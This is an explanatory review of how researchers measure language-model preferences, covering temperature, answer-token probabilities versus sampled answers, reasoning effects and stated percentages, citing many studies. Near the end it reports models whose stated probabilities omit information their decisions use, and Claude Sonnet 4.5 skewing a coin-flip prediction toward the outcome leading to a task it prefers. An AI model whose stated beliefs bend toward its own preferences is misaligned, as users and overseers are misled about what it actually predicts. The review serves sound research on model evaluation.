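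In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.3-70B compared pairs of 15 countries on six traits, such as which has "better vibes" or is more democratic, and could write up to 768 tokens of reasoning before choosing. Varying the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2 changed the choices significantly in 8 of 150 tests, about as many as chance alone would produce at the 5% significance level. Changing the context of the question, for example from writing a news article to writing a Reddit post, changed the choices significantly in 22 of 60 tests.

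If majorities often reversed at low temperatures, this experiment should have found more than 8 differences. But its design makes changes in close choices hard to detect, because Trhlik and colleagues kept only decisions in which the model chose the same country in both orders. For a pair that splits 70–30 in each order, two independent answers both favor the first country 49% of the time and both favor the second 9% of the time. Keeping only matching answers therefore changes the split to 49 to 9, or 84–16, just as halving the temperature would. It also discards 42% of the answers for such a pair, but almost none for a pair with a firm preference.

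### Checks that compare strengths

Temperature does have an effect in studies that measure how concentrated the choices are. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) tested ten temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0 in six settings. In every setting, temperature significantly changed the probability of the most favored option, the combined share of the top five, and the entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. Results at low and high temperatures differed by roughly one standard deviation or more in 13 of the 18 comparisons. The study used a temperature of 0.2 for its main results, and the strength of the same models' preferences would have looked different at 1.0.

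Temperature can also change the estimated effect of adding information. Suppose mentioning a paddle raises the kayak's share from 45% to 55% at temperature 1, a change of 10 percentage points. At temperature 0, the choice flips from the horse to the kayak, a change of 100 points. If the paddle instead raises the share from 60% to 90%, the change is 30 points at temperature 1 and zero at temperature 0. An average over many questions at temperature 0 therefore measures how often the information moves a share past 50%, not the size of the shift.

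*Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (2026) shows that the sampling method can affect a study's conclusions. It measures how much a detail associated with a social group influences a model's choices and compares that influence with a reference value. The main analyses use one answer per prompt, mostly at temperature 0. As a check, the researchers sampled DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash twenty times per prompt at temperature 1 in two of the experiment's conditions. In one, the detail carried no useful information, and the model relied on it too much under both methods. In the other, the estimated effect was close to the reference with single answers (22.2 points) but below it with repeated sampling (16.3 points). The check changed both the temperature and the number of answers, so it can't separate their effects.

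One apparent exception is *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026), which compared simulated preferences with those of real people. Lowering either the temperature or top-p to 0.2 made no significant difference to how well the two matched, and the simulated preferences stayed widely spread, with an average entropy of 0.94 at both settings. If the model had been choosing between two letters, the favored letter would have had at least half the probability, so a top-p of 0.2 would have removed the other one and reduced the entropy to zero. The spread must have come from something else, perhaps differences between prompts or a model that wrote out the shares itself, and temperature has little influence on a split that sampling didn't create.

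### Trade-offs are more stable than strengths

Researchers can avoid much of the problem by measuring trade-offs, as they can with differences in κ. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* gave Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro 240 choices between hotel rooms in Hong Kong. The main experiments used temperature 0, and a check repeated the choices ten times at 0.7.

Like Kireyev, the researchers divided the weight on each feature by the weight on price. At temperature 0, with both features on a common scale, the fit for GPT-4o gives a weight of 3.72 to hotel club access and −3.12 to price. Converted back into money, the ratio of these weights implies that GPT-4o would pay HK$1,349 for club access. If sampling noise halved both weights, GPT-4o's choices would look less decisive, but the estimate would still be HK$1,349 because the ratio would not change.

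At temperature 0 there is no sampling noise, but any choice the simple utility function fails to predict still counts as noise in the fit. Raising the temperature adds a second source of noise, which should shrink all the weights by roughly the same proportion.

The results mostly fit this expectation. The amounts at temperature 0 were similar overall to those at 0.7, although estimates from single runs at 0.7 varied widely for Llama and very little for Gemini. Wording had a much larger effect than temperature. Removing the description of what the club offers reduced the amount Llama would pay for access from HK$1,874 to HK$864.

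Ratios of utilities also depend on context. Trhlik and colleagues calculated how many units of one outcome each model would trade for another in five contexts: four writing tasks and the question on its own. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Dividing one utility by another removes a common scale factor such as temperature, but it can't remove a change in what the model favors.

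### Using temperature to change sensitivity

In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) varied the temperature to test whether a measure of decision quality would change with it. The measure, α, plays the same role as the precision β in Abels and colleagues' model but applies to expected utility. An agent with α = 0 chooses at random. Fitting α also requires estimating the agent's beliefs and utilities, which the choices barely constrain.

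GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each did two tasks at five temperatures, making about 300 choices at each temperature. In one task they decided which insurance claims to investigate, and in the other they chose between gambles on urns, some with unknown contents. If temperature adds noise to the choices, α should fall as temperature rises.

| Model and task | Change in α per unit of temperature | 90% interval | Probability that α falls |
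|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insurance | −24.6 | −52.4 to −6.7 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o, urns | −38.4 | −72.1 to −10.0 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, insurance | −2.9 | −42.9 to 30.8 | 0.56 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, urns | −15.0 | −52.2 to 19.6 | 0.77 |

Helzner detected a decline in both GPT-4o cases and in neither Claude case. The Claude results are inconclusive. In the insurance task, the experiment could reliably detect only a slope of about −36 or steeper, so it could easily have missed a decline as large as GPT-4o's. Anthropic's interface also limited Claude's temperature to 1, whereas GPT-4o's went up to 1.5.

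Even for GPT-4o, α fell much less than the one-token formula predicts. If sampling were the only source of noise, α would be inversely proportional to the temperature, and would fall to a fifth of its value as the temperature rose from 0.3 to 1.5. In the urn task it fell by about half, from 107 to 52. At temperature 0, where the formula gives an infinite value, it was only 110. Most of the apparent noise in the fit at low temperatures must therefore come from something other than sampling, such as a mismatch between the fitted utilities and how the model evaluates the gambles.

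The decline is harder to interpret because temperature affected both steps of the procedure. GPT-4o first wrote an assessment of each claim or gamble, then chose between the options based on these assessments. A lower α could mean that it chose less reliably, wrote worse assessments, or both.

### Models with a fixed temperature

Researchers can't run these checks on every model, because some leading reasoning models don't let users set the temperature. The hotel study left out the GPT-5 family because those models don't support temperature 0. *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* included GPT-5.6 Terra, but ran it with its default sampling and the other models at temperature 0. Hosseini and colleagues used the default temperature for all four of their models, and defaults can differ between companies.

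This makes comparisons between models less reliable. Two models with the same logit gap of 0.85 would look very different if one ran at temperature 0 and the other at 1, because the first would always choose the kayak and the second would split 70–30. Using the same temperature for both doesn't fully solve the problem, because κ can still differ. For reasoning models, even knowing the temperature wouldn't be enough, because temperature affects every token of the reasoning. Multiplying the log-odds of the final answers by the temperature therefore wouldn't recover a logit gap.

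### What a study needs to report

For readers to interpret a 70–30 split as a strength of preference, a study has to report the temperature, any top-p or top-k setting, whether the program applies truncation before or after the temperature, and whether the model wrote anything before its answer. It should also report the number of runs, the share for each order of the options, and how it treated invalid answers, since temperature interacts with all of these. Reporting "default settings" is not enough, because a company can change its defaults.

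If the temperature is adjustable, sampling at a second setting can test whether the split depends only on a single logit gap. If it does, then for one-letter answers without truncation, the log-odds multiplied by the temperature should be the same at both temperatures within each order of the options. A model that splits 70–30 at temperature 1 should therefore split 84–16 at 0.5. About 200 runs at each temperature would usually be enough to detect the difference. If the product changes, the split depends on something else, and this formula can't be used to convert between temperatures.

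When the temperature is fixed and undisclosed, a study can still report which option the model chooses more often at that setting and estimate trade-offs, such as how much money would make the model switch. But it can't measure the strength of the preference on a scale that is comparable across models.

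## Do answer-token probabilities and sampled answers agree?

A researcher can estimate how often a model chooses the kayak by counting its sampled answers, reading the probabilities it assigns to the tokens "A" and "B", or asking it to state a percentage. These three methods can give different numbers for the same question.

### When counting and reading must agree

A researcher can estimate the split by asking the question in, say, 100 fresh contexts and dividing the number of kayak answers by the number of valid answers. Alternatively, the researcher can send the question once and record the probabilities of the possible next tokens. If the kayak is option A, and "A" has a probability of 70% and "B" 30%, that single call gives the 70–30 split. A second call measures the split with the options in the other order.

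Answer-token probabilities and sampled answers must agree, apart from sampling error, if the answer is a single token and the program samples at temperature 1 without truncation. Each sampled answer is then a random draw from those probabilities. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) checked this by asking OLMo-7B a set of survey questions 100 times each. The average Wasserstein distance (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the sampled shares and the token probabilities was 0.034. On a two-option question, that would be a gap of about 3 percentage points, which chance alone could produce with 100 answers.

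With other sampling settings, the sampled answers no longer match the token probabilities, because the program applies those settings after the network computes its logits. At temperature 0.5, the kayak gets 84% of the sampled answers, but its probability before temperature scaling is still 70%.

### Probability on other tokens

Suppose "A" has a probability of 52.5%, "B" has 22.5% and other tokens share the remaining 25%. Researchers usually renormalise by dividing each letter's probability by the sum of the two. The share for "A" is then 52.5/75, or 70%.

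This matches a count that discards invalid answers only if the other tokens never lead to a valid one. A model that starts with "I", for example, may go on to write "I choose the horse". The kayak's true share would be 52.5% if all the runs that start with another token ended with the horse, and 77.5% if they all ended with the kayak. The first-token probabilities don't determine where the share lies between these limits.

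A vocabulary can also contain several tokens for one letter, such as "A" with and without a space before it. Suppose the versions without a space have probabilities of 40% for "A" and 10% for "B", and the versions with a space have 30% and 20%. Counting only the versions without a space gives an 80–20 split, while counting both gives 70–30. Buchanan and Foster added the probabilities of all tokens that match a label when spaces and capitalization are ignored, which gave seven tokens for "A" in Llama 3.1. In other prompts, this rule could wrongly count the "a" in "a kayak" as a choice of option A.

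### When the first token isn't the answer

Reading the first token made more sense for older models. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that models such as GPT-3 followed instructions poorly and often wrote text that was hard to interpret, so researchers ranked the options by probability instead. Chat models follow instructions better, but they may begin with "Sure" or refuse to answer.

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) asked six chat models 414 survey questions and compared the option with the highest first-token probability to the one in the written answer. The two differed in 66.2% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and in 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Refusals caused many of the mismatches, but the prompt could also distort the probabilities. When the prompt included a sample question with "Answer: C", "C" had the highest first-token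 probability about 85% of the time for the larger Llama 2, while the written answers varied much more.

These rates are for models from 2023, but the causes still matter. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) distinguishes answers that don't start with an option letter, such as "I believe the answer is A", from answers that start with "A" as an ordinary word, such as "A possible answer could be C". Renormalising can't correct the second kind, because the opening "A" looks like a valid choice.

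The remedy in the paper's title is to write the beginning of the model's answer for it, so that a letter naturally comes next. Buchanan and Foster started the answers of open-weight models with the words "I choose Option". For the other models, they put those words at the end of the prompt. Ten of their twelve models then gave a permitted letter at least 96% of the time.

Prefilling can change what the readout measures, because a model that would normally refuse to choose in half its runs may give a letter in all of them. The result shows which option the model favors when it has to answer, but not how often a user would receive each answer.

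### Reading the probability at the deciding token

Another solution is to let the model write freely, then measure the probabilities at the first token that settles the choice. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (Sun and Zhang, 2025) calls the renormalised probabilities at this token the "model belief" and the sampled answer the "model choice".

GPT-4o was told that it was in a store to buy diapers and asked to choose Pampers, Huggies or neither. Huggies always cost 30 cents each, while the price of Pampers varied from 25 to 40 cents in one-cent steps. The prompt was run 1,000 times at each of the 16 prices, at temperature 1. Most answers began with "I would choose" or "I would choose to buy". The token that determined the choice was, on average, about the sixth, so the first token's probabilities would have given very little information about the choice.

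The demand curves from counted answers and from token probabilities were almost identical. Sun and Zhang prove that, at temperature 1 without truncation, the share of sampled answers and the average token probability must agree in the long run, even when the text before the choice varies. Suppose a model opens with "I would choose" in 80% of runs and then picks the kayak with probability 0.8. In the other 20%, it opens with "Based on" and then picks the kayak with probability 0.3. The average probability is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70, so over many runs the model picks the kayak about 70% of the time.

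P(A) = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70

The readout is 80% or 30% in any one run, but it averages 70% over many runs, as the counted answers do.

The advantage of reading the probabilities is precision. Let b be the kayak's probability at the deciding token in one run, and count a kayak answer as 1 and a horse answer as 0. Then

variance of answers = variance of b + average of b × (1 − b)

The first term comes from differences in the text before the choice, and the second from the final random draw. Reading the token probabilities removes the second term. In the diaper study, the average variance was 0.1109 for counted answers and 0.0046 for token probabilities, so counting answers takes about 24 times as many runs to reach the same precision.

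Sun and Zhang also estimated how strongly the choices responded to price. To come within 10% of the benchmark estimate 95% of the time, they needed 93 runs per price when counting answers and 5 when reading probabilities. To come within 5%, they needed 383 and 16 runs, respectively.

At temperatures other than 1, token probabilities and counted answers can differ. When Sun and Zhang varied the temperature with Pampers priced at 31 cents, temperatures below 1 exaggerated the majority choice's share of the counted answers, while the token probabilities stayed close to the true share. Above 1, both moved toward an equal split, but the counted answers moved further. Temperature can affect the token probabilities because it changes the text that comes before the choice.

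### Near-certain answers after reasoning

Suppose a model reasons before it answers, and 70 of 100 chains of reasoning end in favor of the kayak and 30 in favor of the horse. At the end of each chain, the network gives 99% probability to the option that the chain supports. A researcher who reads the probabilities in only one run will miss the 70–30 split and see 99% for one option, which could look like a nearly certain preference.

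Averaging the readouts over all 100 runs still gives about 70% (0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 69.6%). But averaging takes almost as many runs as counting the sampled answers, because each run's reasoning has already largely determined its answer. The table compares the number of runs needed to estimate the kayak's share to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence.

| How the model answers | Kayak's probability in one run | Runs if counting | Runs if reading |
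|---|---|---|---|
| One letter | 70% | About 320 | 1 |
| One of two short openings, then a choice | 80% or 30% | About 320 | About 60 |
| Reasoning, then a choice | 99% or 1% | About 325 | About 310 |

Sun and Zhang caution that their method is harder to use with reasoning models. The deciding token can be hard to find because companies may hide the reasoning and a model may weigh several options before it settles on one. The example shows that even finding the token may not help much.

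Experiments confirm that reasoning before answering can concentrate a model's probability on one answer. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, asked models which of two texts was better. They measured spread by the standard deviation of the answer distribution, which would be 0.46 for a 70–30 split. On one benchmark, GPT-4o's average fell from 0.065 without reasoning to 0.002 with it. Llama 3.1 8B's fell only from 0.318 to 0.215, so reasoning doesn't make every model nearly certain. The models wrote their reasoning at temperature 0, so the experiment doesn't show how often different reasoning would have led to the opposite verdict.

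Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, found a similar effect in seven models on exam questions in 57 subjects. All seven gave their chosen letter a higher average probability when they reasoned first, and the increase was larger for wrong answers than for right ones. Better answers can't fully explain the increase, because the models' probabilities matched their accuracy less well even on questions where reasoning left the answer unchanged.

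Researchers can also read the probabilities before the reasoning is complete. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) interrupts DeepSeek-R1 partway through, inserts the beginning of an answer and reads the probabilities of the letters. These probabilities show which answer the model would give if it had to stop there. To find out how often the reasoning would end with each option, researchers have to let it continue many times from the same point.

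Turning reasoning off can change the choices, so it doesn't solve the problem. *Incoherent Values?* wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best, and compared them with fixed alternatives. A model passed a comparison if it chose each version at least as often as any worse one. GPT-5.4 passed 41.3% of comparisons without reasoning and 58.6% with it, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano passed 25.3% without and 58.2% with. This is compatible with *GYROval*'s finding that reasoning left 90–97% of choices unchanged, because a single reversal among the seven versions is enough to fail a comparison. Still, a 70–30 split without reasoning may not predict the split with it.

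### Asking the model for a percentage

Some studies ask reasoning models to state a probability instead. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) asks models whether an animal fits a series of questions and answers. For models that don't reason, it reads the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" and renormalises them, but it asks reasoning models to write the probabilities down. A difference between the two groups could therefore come partly from how the probabilities were obtained.

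A model could write that it would choose the kayak 70% of the time and then choose it every time, because nothing in the sampling process makes a stated percentage match the model's choices. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, compared stated percentages with letter probabilities for three open-weight models on questions from the World Values Survey. The two measures had the same top answer on only 56–68% of questions when the prompt named no group. When the prompt asked how a typical person from a particular country would answer, they disagreed on 37% of questions on average.

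Liu and colleagues argue that, when the readouts disagree, the model never gives the answer with the highest stated percentage. This is true for one-letter answers at temperature 0. At temperature 1, the model would sometimes give that answer, at a rate set by the letter's probability.

The stated percentages were also spread much more evenly than the letter probabilities. Their average entropy was between 0.83 and 0.87, compared with 0.17 to 0.51 for the letter probabilities and 0.77 for real people's answers. The stated percentages therefore matched the spread of human opinion better, but the two methods were about equally good at identifying the most popular answer. A good match can also be accidental. OLMo 3.1 32B's stated percentages matched opinion in Mongolia better than in all but one of the other countries and regions, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Liu and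 colleagues attribute this to Mongolian opinion being almost evenly divided.

Stated percentages can also change from one run to the next. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* asked models to divide probability among 300 airports as travel destinations. A single response from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave probability to between 15 and 19 airports, depending on where the trip started, but 20 responses together covered 32 to 43. The most probable destinations stabilized quickly, and most of the remaining variation was among unlikely ones.

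*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) describes another method: asking for 30 sampled answers in one response. These are not equivalent to 30 separate runs, because the model generates each answer with the earlier ones in its context and may balance them.

### What closed models allow

Researchers can read every logit of an open-weight model, but companies decide which probabilities users can see from their closed models. *MORABLES* (2025) reports that OpenAI's interface gave the probabilities of GPT-4o's 20 most likely tokens, but that Claude 3.5, Gemini Flash 2.0 and o3-mini had no such option. Liu and colleagues read token probabilities from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 2026. Buchanan and Foster write that they counted samples from GPT-4o because OpenAI's interface doesn't expose these probabilities. However, Liu and colleagues obtained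 them from the same version of the model.

Twenty tokens are usually enough for a choice between "A" and "B", but not for a choice among 300 airports. If a token isn't among the 20, the researcher knows only that its probability is no higher than the lowest probability listed.

When only samples are available, very strong preferences are hard to tell apart. A 99–1 split has log-odds of about 4.6 and a 99.99–0.01 split has about 9.2, so on the weak-preference reading the utility gap is twice as large in the second case. Yet 50 runs will produce no minority answers about 60% of the time with the first split and almost always with the second. The researcher also can't measure how much of the variation arises before the answer token and how much arises at it.

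### Which readout to use

| Question | Suitable readout |
|---|---|
| How often will users receive each answer? | Count complete answers, including refusals, at the settings that users have |
| How strongly does the model favor an option when it answers immediately? | Read the letter probabilities in both orders and report how much probability falls on other tokens |
| How often does reasoning lead to each option? | Count the final answers from many separate chains |
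| How strongly does one chain of reasoning support its answer? | Read the letter probabilities at the end of that chain |
| What does the model say about its own choices or a group's opinions? | Ask for percentages |

Comparing answer-token probabilities with sampled answers from the same runs can show where a 70–30 split arises. If the kayak's probability at the deciding token is about 70% in every run, the split comes from sampling that token. If the probability is about 99% in some runs and 1% in others, the earlier text has already determined the choice. That text could differ between runs because different personas wrote it, or because one persona happened to begin with a different argument.

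## Could the split express uncertainty about facts?

Two chains of reasoning can also end in different answers because the model is unsure of the facts. Suppose a model has to fund one of two aid programmes, cares only about saving as many lives as possible, and is 70% confident that programme A saves more lives than programme B. Over many runs, it chooses A 70% of the time. This model strongly prefers saving more lives but doesn't know which programme does so, and it would be misleading to report that it weakly prefers A.

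But being 70% confident that programme A is better doesn't by itself lead to a 70–30 split. Suppose the better programme saves 1,000 lives and the worse one 600. Choosing A then saves 0.7 × 1,000 + 0.3 × 600 = 880 lives on average, and choosing B saves 720. A chooser who maximizes expected value picks A in every run, and would still do so with 51% confidence.

Uncertainty can produce a 70–30 split if the model matches its choices to its belief, choosing A with a probability of 0.7 because it is 70% confident in A. The split can also arise if the belief varies between runs, so that A looks better in 70% of them. Or the model may make noisy comparisons of the options' expected values. This is the weak-preference reading, except that the utility gap depends on the model's beliefs as well as its values.

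### Choosing in proportion to confidence

Matching is a worse way to save lives than always choosing A, because it selects the better programme 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²) rather than 70%. *Explaining Human Choice Probabilities with Simple Vector Representations* (2025) describes probability matching as common in experiments where people choose repeatedly between options, although they would do better by always picking the option that is rewarded most often.

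Language models might match for a different reason, which is how developers train them to predict text. For each token in the training text, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that token. Suppose that passages comparing the two programmes continue with "A" 70% of the time and "B" 30% of the time, and nothing earlier in a passage indicates which will follow. If the network gives "A" a probability of q, its average penalty is

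−0.7 × ln(q) − 0.3 × ln(1 − q)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), so the penalty is lowest at q = 0.7, where it is 0.61. A network that gives "A" a probability of 99% has a penalty of 1.39. Training therefore pushes the network toward a forecast of 70%, regardless of how many lives are at stake, and sampling at temperature 1 turns that forecast into a 70–30 split.

The same pressure can affect whole answers. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled several answers to each question at temperature 1 and grouped those that meant the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They call a model calibrated if, among questions where the largest group contains 70% of the answers, that group is correct about 70% of the time. If the group were correct only 60% of the time, the model could lower its training penalty by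 moving some probability to other answers. They argue that training should make this change if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will be distributed.

This argument predicts calibration only in base models that answer directly. Nakkiran and colleagues tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions, and the results matched the prediction. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned first. Models trained further to follow instructions (instruction-tuned models) were not reliably calibrated in any format. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average but increased the calibration error by 13.1%.

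Even in a base model, the split may reflect how people write rather than what is likely to be true. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) points out that "Heads" and "The coin landed on Heads" describe the same event, but the model's probabilities for them reflect how often people use each phrase. If charities advertise programme A more heavily than B, "A" may be the more common continuation even when most of the evidence favours B.

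Chat models don't generally match probabilities that they read in a prompt. In a separate task in *Do Language Models Mix?*, the prompt told each model to choose one letter with a given probability, from 1% to 99%, and the other letter the rest of the time. When the two probabilities were unequal and the models reasoned first, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always chose the likelier letter. GPT-6 Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 replies. The models apparently understood the instruction, because their average error fell to between 0.9 and 3 percentage points when they could request random numbers. *Failure to Mix* (2025) had earlier found similar difficulties in Gemini 2.5 Pro and seven other models.

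A chat model that reasons and concludes "I am 70% confident in A" will therefore probably choose A every time, not 70% of the time. A 70–30 split that matches the model's confidence is more plausible when the model answers with one letter and its uncertainty appears only in the logits. Turning reasoning off reduced Qwen3.8's average error in matching requested probabilities from 18.4 points to 9.1, but Gemma 4 still always chose the more likely letter.

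### Beliefs that vary between runs

A model that always acts on its belief can still split 70–30 if the belief changes from run to run. Suppose its confidence in A follows a normal distribution with an average of 55% and a standard deviation of 9.5 percentage points. It would choose A in the 70% of runs where its confidence exceeds 50%. If its average confidence were 70%, with the same standard deviation, it would choose A in 98% of runs. If this explanation is right, a 70–30 split suggests that the model's average confidence is close to 50%.

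Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured how much beliefs vary in this way. They asked Gemma 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 to reason about uncertain cases, such as whether a patient has kidney disease, and saved five chains of reasoning for each case. They then continued each chain several times, asking for a probability each time. About half of the variation in the probabilities for the same case came from differences between the chains, and the rest arose after the reasoning.

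The chain of reasoning also affected decisions. Probabilities and decisions generally predicted each other better when they followed the same chain than when they came from different chains about the same case. Two runs of one model can therefore make different decisions because the reasoning in one run led to a belief of 60% and the reasoning in the other led to 45%.

This resembles a persona mixture, since the choice is firm within each run but differs between runs. Here, though, all the runs share the same goal. If the model learned for certain that A saves more lives, every run should choose A, whereas personas with different values could still disagree.

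### Why choices alone barely separate beliefs from utilities

The noisy-comparison explanation raises a harder problem, which Helzner analyzes formally in the study that included the temperature experiment. In his model, the log-odds of choosing A over B are

α × (expected utility of A − expected utility of B)

where α is the measure from that experiment of how closely choices follow expected utility. Choices depend on beliefs and utilities only through expected utility, so a change in one can make up for a change in the other.

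For example, suppose programme A either saves 1,000 lives or saves nobody, while programme B is certain to save 400. Set the utility of saving nobody to 0 and that of saving 1,000 people to 1. Let p be the model's confidence that A will succeed and *u* the utility it assigns to saving 400. The log-odds of choosing A are then α × (p − *u*). If α is 10, each of the following combinations of p and *u* produces a 70–30 split.

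| Confidence that A succeeds (p) | Utility of saving 400 lives (*u*) | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 48.5% | 0.4 | Values every life equally |
| 58.5% | 0.5 | Somewhat cautious about risk |
| 78.5% | 0.7 | Very cautious about risk |

The model in the bottom row is far more confident in programme A than the one in the top row, but its greater caution cancels this out. Repeating the question can't distinguish the two models. Asking about many different programmes helps somewhat, because a change in beliefs can't usually offset a change in utilities exactly in every question. Even so, Helzner found in simulations that realistic numbers of choices left both beliefs and utilities very uncertain, although they gave useful estimates of α.

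Gambles with stated probabilities could solve this problem in principle. If the prompt gives A a 60% chance of success and the model accepts that figure, the log-odds are α × (0.6 − *u*), which doesn't depend on the model's own estimate of p. Helzner proves that a sufficiently varied set of such gambles determines both α and the utilities. When he combines these gambles with questions that leave the probabilities unstated, he assumes α is the same for both kinds.

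The improvement was tiny at realistic sample sizes. Helzner simulated 100 sets of choices and compared two ways of using 50 questions. One used only ordinary questions, which don't state probabilities, and the other replaced half of them with gambles. The gambles narrowed the uncertainty intervals for the utilities by about 0.8% but didn't detectably change the size of the errors. They didn't detectably improve the estimates of α either, whereas doubling the number of ordinary questions from 25 to 50 reduced the error in α by 27%.

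The simulated choosers were often very noisy, which helps explain the result. The median α was 1, and a chooser with that value picks the best possible outcome over the worst only 73% of the time, so 25 gambles reveal little. Helzner also didn't select the gambles to be as informative as possible. A researcher can ask a language model thousands of well-chosen questions, so the 0.8% is not a general limit.

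However, more answers would not have recovered the models' beliefs in his experiments on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The insurance task had 64 unknown quantities describing beliefs and the urn task had 96, but the 30 claims or gambles in each task gave at most 29 independent comparisons. To learn what a model believes in a case like this, a researcher needs to describe its beliefs more simply or get information about them another way, such as by asking the model.

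### Do stated probabilities explain choices?

Smolin and Wilder tested whether a model's answers to many questions fit a single belief. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players who might secretly be the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. They used 16 prompts for each case, three about how likely something was and thirteen about a decision, such as whether to test the patient.

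The researchers inferred one hidden belief z for each case and modeled each yes-or-no decision as

log-odds of acting = a + b × ln(z / (1 − z))

where a and b are specific to the decision. This formula includes matching as a special case. If a is 0 and b is 1, the model acts with a probability of exactly z, so a belief of 70% gives a 70–30 split. If b is 5, the same belief gives about 99–1, which is close to always acting on the belief. A split of about 70–30 could also come from a belief of 60% with b equal to 2.

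For the most capable models, the inferred belief predicted held-out answers, ranking pairs of cases correctly about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These models' decisions also came closer to switching at a threshold, while weaker models' decisions changed more gradually as the belief rose. Matching is therefore a less plausible explanation of a split in a strong model than in a weak one, at least for decisions like these.

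In the best models, a single stated probability achieved more than 90% of the predictive performance of the belief inferred from the full set of answers. It was much less informative in weak models. Their decisions also depended on the wording, and they often needed more confidence to act when the prompt described the decision as a bet, even though the payoffs were equivalent.

A probability can predict decisions well and still leave out something that affects them. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, without assuming anything about the models' utilities. They asked GPT-5 (with high and minimal reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout for a probability and a diagnosis in separate contexts, so that one answer couldn't influence the other. The models could also decline to diagnose. The four tasks concerned heart disease, diabetes,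 fever in children, and crying in children.

One test checked whether the stated probability reflected all the information the model used to judge the patient's condition. Suppose a model gives each of a hundred patients a 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses only some of them. If the diagnosed patients have the disease more often than the others, the model's decisions reflect information missing from the 30% estimate. The researchers found this discrepancy in all 16 combinations of model and task.

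The discrepancy was usually small for the stronger models. Using the decision in addition to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting a patient's condition by an average of 4.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 15.2% for Llama. Another test checked whether decisions shifted consistently toward a positive diagnosis, or away from a negative one, as the stated probability rose. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly didn't in one, Llama on fever.

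These results limit what a researcher can infer by comparing a model's choices with its stated beliefs. If a model states a probability of 50% for each of two programmes but usually chooses A, it could prefer A, or evidence about A could have influenced its choice but not the probability it stated.

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, used a stricter test, in which the prompt supplied the utilities and only one action was correct for a given belief. In one case, a university had to decide whether to give a student extra support. Unnecessary support cost 100, while failing to help a student who then dropped out cost 1,000. The university should act if the probability of dropping out is above

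100 / (100 + 1,000) = 9.1%

The researchers built 200 cases from 20 datasets and combined each with five pairs of costs and eight ways of describing the decision. They first prompted the models with only the evidence and averaged five stated probabilities. In a new context, they added the costs and asked for a probability and a decision. They tested six small models, versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 with 2 to 12 billion parameters.

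Without reasoning, every model made decisions that were wrong given its own stated probability in a quarter to a half of cases. Choosing at random would be wrong half the time. Prompting the models to reason step by step lowered the error rate to 5–8% in the three best cases. In these small models, a split on a question about aid could easily come from failing to combine beliefs and values correctly, even if both were stable.

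The researchers fine-tuned the models to keep their original belief and choose the action it implied, which helped more in some conditions than in others. Afterwards, three of the models got fewer than 2% of decisions wrong when they reasoned first and the description was of a familiar kind. The six models still got 16–43% wrong when they answered directly and the type of description was new.

The models' stated probabilities also changed when the prompt included the costs, although the evidence was the same. Before fine-tuning, the probabilities from models that answered directly shifted by about 16 to 24 percentage points more than sampling noise would explain. A model can therefore state a different probability when the same prompt also asks for a decision.

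### Preferences that change apparent beliefs

Marks and colleagues describe a more direct case in which a model's preferences affect its predictions. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a user's message about a coin flip. The user wanted the probability of rolling a total of seven with two dice if the coin landed heads, and a script for poisoning a city's water supply as harmfully as possible if it landed tails. The message broke off just before the result, and the model had to continue the text.

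Claude had no reason to expect heads over tails, but it continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" only 1%. In an earlier assessment, the dice question was among its most preferred tasks and the poisoning script among its least preferred. Anyone who read the 88% as a belief would conclude that Claude expected the coin to land on heads.

The researchers paired each of five tasks Claude preferred with each of five it avoided, and assigned the preferred task to heads in one version and tails in another, which gave 50 versions. Across these, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a substantially higher probability to the outcome that led to the preferred task. A habit of writing "heads" can't explain this overall result, because the preferred task was assigned to each side equally often. The base model for Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually stayed near 50%, so the bias must have come from later training.

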